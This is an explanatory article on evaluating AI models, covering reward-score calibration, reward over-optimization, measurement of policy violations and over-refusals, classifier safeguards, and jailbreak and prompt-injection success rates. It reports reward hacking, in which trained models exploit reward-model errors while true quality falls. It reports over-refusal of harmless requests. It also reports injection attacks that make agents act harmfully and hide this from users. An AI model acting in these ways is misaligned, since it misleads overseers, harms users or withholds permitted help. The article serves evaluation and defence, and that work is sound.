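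In the second sense, a calibrated score is an answer's rank among reference answers to the same prompt. If the developer samples 100 answers from the baseline, and the new answer outscores 83 of them and ties with 4, its calibrated score is 0.85. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define it as:

C(x, y) = P( r(x, y) > r(x, z) ) + ½ · P( r(x, y) = r(x, z) )

where z is a random answer from the reference model. Neither a constant added to all the scores for a prompt nor a change of scale affects the result. However, the average of C over the new model's answers is exactly its win rate against the reference model, with the reward model as judge. The reference model's own average is always ½, however good or bad it is. Balashankar and colleagues use C as a training target, and found that it reduced the exploitation of errors in the reward model. In a report, it adds nothing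 to a win rate that people have checked.

In the third sense of calibration, the developer converts each score to the average rating people would give such an answer, for instance 0.7 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent). Unlike the win rate, this rating shows how good an answer is on its own.

### Mapping scores to human ratings

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) set out a full procedure for calibrating scores from a reward model or a model judge. They tested it with a judge that rated each answer from 0 to 100.

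The developer first collects trusted ratings for a random sample of the current model's answers, typically 5% to 25% of them. The sample has to be random because, if staff rate only the answers that look interesting, the map will describe only those answers.

Next, the developer fits a function f that turns scores into expected ratings and never decreases, so that a higher score never leads to a lower prediction. The standard method is isotonic regression. It sorts the answers by score and, wherever the ratings go down instead of up, replaces the offending neighbours with their average. In this example, the second and third answers are out of order:

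| Raw score | Human rating | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The averaging leaves the overall mean unchanged at 0.54. The function is flat beyond the highest and lowest scores in the sample, so it gives the same value to all of a new model's answers that score higher than any answer people have rated. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a warning when more than 5% of scores fall outside that range.

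The function can also account for answer length, which helps when the scores are biased towards long answers. In one set of tests, this raised the share of system pairs ranked in the correct order from 91.8% to 94.4%, but slightly increased the error in the estimated ratings.

A reward model trained on pairs of answers needs an extra step, because its scores can include a different constant for each prompt, which a single calibration function cannot remove. One remedy is to subtract the average score of several baseline answers to the same prompt before fitting that function. This also removes some real information, since a prompt that every model answers badly will then look like any other.

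The developer then applies f to all n answers, rated and unrated, and averages the results. Because f has been fitted to the m rated answers, it may match them too closely, so the estimate includes a correction:

V = (1/n) · Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) · Σ ( Yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(Sⱼ) )

Here S is a raw score, Y is a trusted rating, and f₋ⱼ is the function fitted without answer j. The second term is the average residual (actual rating minus predicted rating).

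Finally, the estimate needs a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in f. Landesberg and Narayan resample the prompts 2,000 times and refit f each time. Their 95% intervals that treated f as exact were much too narrow, containing the true value in only 15% to 52% of trials, depending on the number of prompts and ratings. With refitting and the correction term, the intervals contained it in 93% to 99% of trials. The developer can also use this calculation to decide how to spend money, and should buy more ratings if more than half of the variance comes from fitting f, or more prompts if less than a fifth does.

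### Testing the map on each new model

The map is fitted to rated answers from one model. A new model may write in a style that the reward model scores too highly, even on the same prompts. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting 50 to 200 ratings of each new model's answers and testing whether the average residual is zero.

Suppose the current model has a calibrated score of 0.74 and the new one has 0.78. People then rate 100 of the new model's answers. The map predicts an average of 0.78 for these answers, but the actual average is 0.71, so the average residual is −0.07. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.25/√100 = 0.025, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to −0.02. The interval excludes zero, so the new model fails the test, and its apparent gain of four points was probably a small loss.

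The developer could subtract 0.07 from the calibrated score, but this would correct only the average, not individual scores. Landesberg and Narayan advise refitting the map with ratings of the new model's answers, or else not reporting a level for that model.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. With 100 ratings and the same spread, the test would miss a real shift of 0.03 about 80% of the time. Detecting that shift 80% of the time would take about 540 ratings. Errors can also cancel out. A map that is 0.05 too low for 90% of answers and 0.45 too high for the other 10% has an average residual of zero. Checking each tenth of the score range separately helps only if the overrated answers have similar scores.

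Landesberg and Narayan compared score mapping with the sensitivity and specificity correction that Lee and colleagues use for win rates, on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Mapping the full score gave intervals of ±0.015, while the correction, which uses only the verdict, gave ±0.136. But when they changed the share of wins in the calibration sample from its natural level of about 51% to 30%, the map's estimate was 0.14 too low, and at 70% it was 0.14 too high. The correction's error stayed within 0.007. A new model that is much better than the old one could upset the balance in a similar way, and the map would then underestimate it, which is another reason to test every model.

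### Results on 4,961 prompts

In their main experiment, Landesberg and Narayan ran five systems on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. Three were versions of the same Llama model, one was a larger Llama, and one was told to give confusing, low-quality answers. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored every answer.

With the raw scores, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average in none of 50 repeated trials. After calibration and correction, they contained it about 95% of the time. These figures exclude the unhelpful system, for which the researchers expected the map to fail. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found 0% coverage for uncorrected win rates when the judge was substantially biased, and similar corrections restored coverage.

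Calibration made less difference to the ranking. The raw scores put pairs of systems in the right order 90.9% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the recommended version. A team that only wants to know which system is best therefore gains much less from calibration than one that has to report how good each system is.

The larger Llama and the two variants of the system used for calibration passed the residual test. The unhelpful system failed with an average residual of −0.31, so its calibrated score was nearly a third of the scale too high. Anyone reading a few of its answers would have seen the problem. A separate test on programming tasks was closer to what a developer might meet. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the average residual was −0.065, which was statistically significant but small enough to miss in a casual check.

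The trusted ratings, which Landesberg and Narayan call the "oracle", came from GPT-5, not people, so the 95% coverage measures how often the intervals contained GPT-5's average rating. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano come from the same company and may share biases, such as favoring long answers, and the residual test cannot detect an error they share. Human ratings also vary more, so a developer who uses them should expect wider intervals or higher rating costs. The experiment is good evidence that the statistics work, but it does not show how well a cheap judge can predict human ratings.

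### Why the training reward model must not grade the result

Training pushes a model towards answers that its reward model overrates. This makes the same reward model's scores a poor choice for reporting on the trained model, even though the developer already has them for many of its answers.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers a prompt in one of three ways, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The answers' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the rare third answer gets the highest reward because of an irrelevant feature. Before training, the reward looks sound because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Average acceptability is 0.74. Strong optimization makes the model give the third answer almost every time, so the average reward approaches its maximum while average acceptability falls towards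 0.40.

Calibration before training would not prevent this. The top-scoring answer has a lower rating than the one below it, so isotonic regression would average the two. The result would be 0.88 because the top-scoring answer is so rare. After training, the calibrated score would be close to 0.88 and the true value close to 0.40. A residual test on the trained model's answers would reveal the difference if the ratings came from people or an independent judge.

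Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect, known as over-optimization, in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked the true score. It rose at first and later fell, while the smaller reward models' scores kept climbing. When the model generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true gain followed the formula:

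R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers fitted the formula with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data delayed the decline. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported a similar rise and fall for methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

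Newer work supports the main finding but not the idea that a decline is inevitable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its preferences. The true gain grew roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no real improvement and may do harm. According to the formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by only about 11%.

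*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a decline that did not depend on a reward model standing in for the truth, because the legal questions in its test had known answers. The table shows the training reward and the accuracy on 84 held-out questions early in training:

| Training step | Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

On a larger set of 320 held-out questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. A reader who saw only the reward would have thought training was going well.

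The outcome of optimizing for a reward model's score depends on which errors the model makes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is always too high by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so optimizing for it does no harm. The true score may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, and a developer cannot tell which from the reward alone. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

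The final grade should therefore come from people, or from an automated judge that had no part in training and whose grades people have checked on the new model's answers. A second reward model trained on the same preference data is a poor choice, because it has probably learned many of the same mistakes. The grader should not help choose between versions of the model either, since that is also a form of optimization.

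### What the calibrated score adds to the win rate

A calibrated score estimates how good people would find a model's answers, which a win rate cannot do. It also lets a developer compare kinds of request. A model might win 60% of comparisons on both programming and legal questions but have calibrated scores of 0.85 and 0.45, which would mean its legal answers are poor and the baseline's are even worse. The residual test has to pass on each kind of request separately for such comparisons to be valid. To compare scores between years, people also need to rate some old answers again, since their standards rise.

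The calibrated score is unnecessary when people have rated every answer in the test, because the plain average of their ratings is simpler and more reliable. A team can also omit the score when it only has to choose between two versions of a model that is already good enough, since a win rate compares them directly. If the new model fails the residual test and the team cannot afford more ratings, it should report the win rate and state that it has no reliable estimate of absolute quality.

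## How to measure policy violations and unnecessary refusals

Raters who compare ordinary answers seldom see a dangerous one. Developers therefore need separate tests to measure how often a model breaks its safety rules and how often it refuses requests that the rules allow. They divide the written policy into categories and severity levels, write matching harmful and harmless prompts, label the model's answers, and report both rates for each category.

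### Categories and severity levels

A safety policy covers very different subjects. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 16 policy areas, and OpenAI reports on eight categories for ChatGPT's models, including extremism, self-harm and gore. Each category needs a rule that two judges would apply the same way. A rule on illegal drugs might allow advice on recognising an overdose, forbid instructions for making methamphetamine, and give examples of both allowed and forbidden responses.

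Severity levels rank failures by the harm that could result if someone acted on the answer. A simple scale might run from embarrassment or a small financial loss to many deaths. The level should reflect the answer as well as the request, because a model can respond harmlessly to an appalling request or add dangerous detail to a mild one.

Minor failures usually outnumber serious ones, so a total that doesn't separate failures by severity mostly reflects the minor ones. OpenAI graded misbehaviour by GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to GPT-6 Astra, on 50,319 simulated coding tasks. Its monitor flagged 14.80% of the tasks at severity 1 or 2, and 0.083% at severity 3 or above. If the number of serious flags doubled, the total would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

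### Matched prompts

For every harmful prompt, the developer writes a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a prompt asking how to commit a particular fraud might be paired with one asking how investigators uncovered a famous case of it. A model that reacts to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request will treat both prompts alike, when it should answer only the harmless one.

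Scale AI's *Fortress* is a public test built in this way by a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Experienced testers wrote 500 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless one. They also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, asking whether an answer contains particular pieces of usable information. Three model judges from different companies answer the questions, and the majority decides. The answer's harm score is the percentage of questions that get a yes, and the model's risk score is the average over all the prompts. A fourth model counts refusals of the harmless prompts. Most of the models with both scores date from 2025 or earlier:

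| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Scale AI ranks models by risk score alone, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the top of this list even though it refused a fifth of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 refused about a third as many, and the confidence intervals for the two risk scores overlap, so o3 is arguably the better model. Comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro is more informative because they refused nearly the same share of harmless prompts. Gemini's risk score was two and a half times as high, so Claude Opus 4 was much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

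Pairing also allows a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which the model handles both prompts correctly. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing.

### Partial help and safe alternatives

Many answers neither refuse nor fully comply. Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick colleagues into revealing their passwords. The table shows four possible answers and the label a simple refuse-or-comply test would probably give each.

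| Answer | Simple label | Harmful help | Legitimate help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the email | Complied | Full | None |
| Declines, then lists the tricks that work best | Refused | Partial | Little |
| Declines, then explains how staff can spot such emails | Refused | None | Some |
| "I can't help with that" | Refused | None | None |

The simple label groups the last three answers, although one helps a criminal and another is useful to everyone else. Judging harmful help separately from legitimate help distinguishes these answers.

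Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on one of Anthropic's tests without added instructions, below the 96.34% scored by Claude Opus 5, which came out shortly before it. Anthropic traced most of the gap to prompts about illegal drugs, and much of the gap came from answers that declined and then helped anyway. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injection but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's judges counted such answers as harmful, even though many discouraged drug use, because the company grades this test conservatively to catch more kinds of failure. A charity that gives safety advice to drug users might grade the same answers as good. A report should therefore state how its judges treated partial help.

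Scale AI's yes-or-no questions can score an answer as partly harmful, but averaging the scores hides how the harm is distributed across answers. A risk score of 20 could come from a model that gives complete instructions in a fifth of its answers, or from one that gives a fifth of the details every time. The first model is probably more dangerous, since a fifth of the instructions is often useless. Reporting the share of answers with at least one yes and the share with all yeses would distinguish the two models.

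OpenAI's main metric is now the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which OpenAI's policies allow both the model's answer and any actions it takes. A bare refusal scores the same as a useful alternative, so the metric needs to be paired with a measure of helpfulness. On harmless requests, OpenAI also checks for excessive or judgmental warnings, which is sensible because a model can answer a question about kitchen knives and still lecture the user at length.

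Anthropic counts a long test conversation as a pass only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.30% of single risky prompts but passed only 60% (±14 points) of the conversations. It sometimes agreed, among other faults, that self-harm can bring relief, although the same answers discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human help. Anthropic changed the standing instructions on claude.ai to address this, and the model passed 94% of the conversations there.

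OpenAI counts messages instead, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 90.1% in simulated conversations about self-harm isn't directly comparable with the 60%. If each message independently had a 90.1% chance of being safe, a five-message conversation would be safe throughout only 59% of the time. Failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true figure would be higher. The two companies' prompts and rules also differ, so these scores don't show which model is safer.

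### When most flags are false alarms

A judge's mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 0.1% of its answers to a representative set of prompts. The judge flags nine in ten real violations (a sensitivity of 90%) and wrongly flags one in 200 acceptable answers (a specificity of 99.5%). For 100,000 answers, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
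|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 500 | 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | 590 | 99,410 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 590 answers, which gives a violation rate of 0.59%, almost six times the true rate. Only 90 of those flags, or about 15%, are correct. The judge is fairly accurate, but acceptable answers are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are real violations. On a hard-case set where 10% of answers break the rules, about 95% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

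False alarms also make it harder to compare models. If a new model broke the rules twice as often, in 0.2% of its answers, the judge's figure would rise only from 0.59% to 0.68%. A change in writing style could easily raise the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, which would have almost the same effect.

The correction used for win rates works here on paper:

(0.0059 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0009 / 0.895 ≈ 0.1%

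The developer would have to know the specificity almost exactly, because an estimate of 99.4% instead of 99.5% makes the corrected violation rate slightly negative. Measuring the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 acceptable answers with human labels.

It is far cheaper for people to review all 590 flagged answers. If they judge correctly, they will confirm 90 violations and dismiss the rest. This removes the false alarms but leaves the violations that the judge missed, so people also need to review a random sample of the unflagged answers. The estimate then combines the two:

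violation rate = (confirmed flags + unflagged answers × share of violations in the sample) / all answers

The sample of unflagged answers has to be large. In the example, a sample of 2,000 would most likely contain no violations. When reviewers find none in n answers, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate among unflagged answers is about 3/n. For 2,000 answers, that limit is 0.15%, which would allow about 150 missed violations. The reviewers would then know only that the overall rate is probably between 0.09% and 0.24%. If they checked 10,000 answers and still found no violations, the upper limit on the overall rate would fall to 0.12%.

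A developer can save labour by sampling more heavily from the answers that the judge nearly flagged, where most of the missed violations are likely to be. The developer then has to weight each reviewed answer by the number of answers it represents. If reviewers check one in ten of the near misses and one in 100 of the rest, a violation among the near misses counts as 10 and one among the rest counts as 100. Reviewers should also see flagged and unflagged answers mixed together, without the judge's labels, which could influence them.

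Over-refusal rates need the same treatment, because good models now refuse so few harmless requests that a judge's false alarms could outnumber the real refusals.

### Reading the results by category

OpenAI calls its hard-case set the Production Benchmarks. The table compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model by the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules, using figures OpenAI published in August 2026.

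| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.9% | 92.2% |

A simple average of the eight categories fell by only two points, from 94.2% to 92.2%. The scores for gore and sexual content fell by about six points each, and OpenAI found that these were the only statistically significant changes. OpenAI has an additional safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

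A change that is not statistically significant may still be real, particularly if the test is small. The extremism scores would be consistent with a set of 53 conversations, with three failures for the older model and five for the newer one. A test of that size could miss a doubling of the failure rate. Even a perfect score on 53 prompts would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% on similar prompts. Reports should therefore give the number of prompts in each category.

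OpenAI warns that these error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The set contains only hard cases, so the gore score does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol breaks the rules in 23.5% of conversations about gore, or of all conversations. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI would need to know what share of traffic resembles these cases. If one conversation in 10,000 did, those conversations would add about 2 violations per 100,000 conversations (0.235 × 0.0001), and easier conversations would add an unknown number more. OpenAI introduced this set because models had come close to the maximum on its earlier tests. A score can therefore fall from one report to the next only because the developer chose harder prompts.

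For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that results on all its safety tests were level with GPT-5.6 Sol's or better. The biology results are less tidy than its chart of safe handling against helpfulness, on which Astra leads in both directions:

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe answers | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe answers | 91.1% | 97.0% |
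| Benign: not needlessly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Dual-use requests are for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses, such as help with a difficult experiment on a virus. Astra was much safer on these and on the severe prompts, but it needlessly refused 2.2% of benign prompts, compared with 1.1%. That may well be a good tradeoff in biology, where the worst outcomes are so bad. But a biologist choosing a model would still want to know about the extra refusals, which the chart doesn't show.

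Anthropic's overall figures cover a similar range. Without added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of harmful requests about child safety and 95.69% of risky requests about disordered eating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted "some noticeable slippage" on some harmlessness metrics for its successor, Fable 5.2. He was not worried, partly because he suspected that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong. Human reviewers could test that suspicion by reading the answers the judge marked as failures.

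Developers also need to repeat both measurements after any late change to a model's refusals. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that those models had become easier to jailbreak, then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Such a change can raise the over-refusal rate, and earlier results no longer describe the released model.

### The model and the system around it

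Users usually reach a model through a system that also includes classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden content. These may block an exchange or pass the request to a weaker model. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests in the previous section without these production safeguards. The results indicate what could happen if the safeguards failed, but they don't measure what users receive, so the full system needs its own rows for violations and over-refusals.

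Anthropic sells the same model with two sets of safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong protections in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A test of the model alone gives one result for both products, but a biologist could have very different experiences with them.

In June 2026, the release of Claude Fable 5 started a dispute about how to score such a system. Its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. Customers who connected through the API, the interface for other companies' software, got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers dealt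 with this. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers, which made up about 8% of its main test, as Fable 5's own. Vals AI published scores under two rules:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

Both rules are defensible. The left-hand column shows what customers get with the fallback, and the right-hand column shows what they get without it. Neither isolates Fable 5's own ability. The classifiers were active mainly in a few subjects, so the science score fell sharply while the overall score hardly changed.

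*Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long tasks, tried to separate the two models' results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. This gap does not measure the fallback's effect on the pass rate, since the two groups contained different tasks and one may have been harder. A fair comparison runs the same tasks with and without the safeguards. Anthropic did this for the next version, as the blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. Cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss, although paddo says the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

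A model's over-refusal rate by itself can differ greatly from the rate for the full system, including its safeguards. Anthropic described Fable 5's over-refusal rates as very low, and in a later rerun of its tests the model by itself refused only 0.01% of benign prompts. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), wrote that around 5% of ordinary queries set off the safeguards. In the week of the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The 5% is a rough figure for a different mix of prompts, and it includes some requests that deserved blocking, though probably few. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, at least 98% of the interventions would have been false alarms affecting legitimate users.

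A tester can count interventions only if the system reveals them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Anthropic also planned to reduce the quality of answers about building advanced AI models without telling the user. It dropped this plan a day after announcing the model, following an outcry, and openly switched these requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Under the original plan, an outside tester would have recorded poor answers from Fable 5 without knowing that a safeguard had caused them.

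Blocking fewer requests is an improvement only if the system still catches the harmful ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks is not enough to confirm this, because a weaker classifier would also block fewer requests. A system report should include the share of harmful requests caught as well as the number of blocks.

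SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both correct and unnecessary refusals when it tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. That second increase was much larger than the one in OpenAI's own biology test of the model alone, but the prompts differed, so the safeguards may not account for all of the difference.

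To produce the system rows, a tester records whether the intended model or a weaker fallback model answered each prompt, or whether the system blocked the exchange, and then labels whatever the user received. Answers from the fallback model count towards the system's violation rate too, and a weaker model may be easier to misuse. paddo notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model. For harmless prompts, the report should give the share blocked and the share downgraded separately, because a user who gets a slightly worse answer about proteins loses much less than one who gets no answer.

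## How to measure resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most of the tests in the previous section use plainly worded requests. An attacker rewords the request, tries again after a refusal, or hides instructions in something the model will read. Testers usually report an attack success rate, and they normally count all the attempts at one goal as a single attack, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains. A goal is one forbidden result, such as a guide to building a phishing website. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 100 goals, and 50 of the 2,000 attempts work. If those 50 successes cover 30 goals, the attack success rate is 30%, although only 2.5% of the attempts succeeded.

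### What to report with the rate

An attack success rate depends on at least six conditions, and a report should state all of them.

| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Goals | Which forbidden results the testers sought, how many, and how they chose them |
| Access | What the attacker controls, such as the user's message or a web page that the model reads |
| Budget | Attempts per goal, length of conversations, time or money spent, and whether the attacker can learn from the model's replies |
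| Success criterion | What counts as a success, and how the tester combines several attempts at one goal |
| Judge | Who or what labelled the answers, with error rates for each model |
| System | The exact model version, its settings, and which safeguards were on |

Poorly chosen test prompts can make a model look unsafe when its answers are acceptable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly called for an answer that broke OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported attack success rates of over 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and treated them as evidence of weak safeguards.

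In a prompt-injection test, the user's request is legitimate and the attacker controls only part of what the model reads, such as an email. The forbidden result is often an action, such as sending a file to a stranger. Gray Swan ran a public competition of this kind, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, attackers had to make the model act harmfully and also hide this from the user (Dziemian, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 2026). Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The rates would probably have been higher if the harmful action alone had been enough.

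Reports of injection resistance should also include performance on normal tasks, because a model that ignored every email and web page would resist all injections. When Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini to ignore injected instructions, it reported a lower attack success rate and little change in performance on normal tasks.

The judge's error rates need to be measured separately for each model because equal overall accuracy can still bias a comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge flags 90% of real successes and 30% of failed attacks on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second, the measured success rates would be 60% and 46%. The second model would look safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

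### Comparing different set-ups

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measurement is accurate. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. One earlier paper reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts against a Llama 2 model, while an established method succeeded on 31%. The researchers generated 392 answers to each prompt for the new method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but they generated only one answer to each prompt for the established method. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one 98% of the time, so the new method's lead could have come largely from the extra tries.

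Repeating an unaltered request can be surprisingly effective. Chouldechova and colleagues gave a smaller Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests and sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so small differences between their results mean little. Testers who want to show that an attack works should compare it with plain repetition at the same number of attempts.

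Attack success rates also depend on whether the attacker can respond to the model. Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails* (2025) describes Cisco's tests of eight models with downloadable weights. Single prompts succeeded a little over a tenth of the time on average. When an automated attacker could adapt its prompts over a conversation, the average rose above 60%, and one model reached 92.78%. Comparing one model's single-prompt rate with another's conversation rate would therefore show almost nothing about which was safer.

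Developers' reports differ in many of these conditions at once. VentureBeat compared how four companies document prompt injection. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on an outside benchmark, with an automated attack tool, and in 129 of its own browser environments, whereas OpenAI used an internal evaluation for GPT-5.5. Meta, which releases its models' weights, had no equivalent system card. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare these safeguards across models.

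The reliable way to compare two models is to run both through the same test, with the same goals, attacker, budget and judge. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that small evaluations have wide confidence intervals. More attempts narrow those intervals, but they don't make two rates comparable if the rates measure different things.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, uses a common test to calculate a "resilience gap". This is the share of safe answers to ordinary harmful prompts minus the share when publicly known jailbreaks are applied to those prompts. The same evaluators judge both sets of answers. The gap separates the effect of the attack from the model's usual behaviour, but it should not be reported alone. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 85%, but it is much less safe.

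### One attempt or many

If each attempt at a goal has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

any-of-k success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, this is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100.

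The formula works for a single prompt, but a test covers many prompts, and their average rate is not enough to predict the results of repeated attempts. The table shows three models that all have an average rate of 1% on the first try, and gives the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeds.

| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | Half fail 2% of the time, half never | 1% always fail, the rest never |
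|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |

A patient attacker can eventually get almost anything from the first model. Repeating a failed request doesn't help against the last model, but a few requests work every time. Its developer could find those requests and fix how the model responds to them, while the first model needs a general improvement or a limit on repeated attempts.

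The first model is the worst case for a given average. If prompt i has a success probability pᵢ and the average of these is p̄, then:

average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. When successes are concentrated on a few weak prompts, many of the extra attempts go to prompts that the attacker has already broken. Applying the formula to the average rate therefore gives an upper bound on the share of prompts broken within k attempts, which is exact only if every prompt is equally vulnerable or k is 1.

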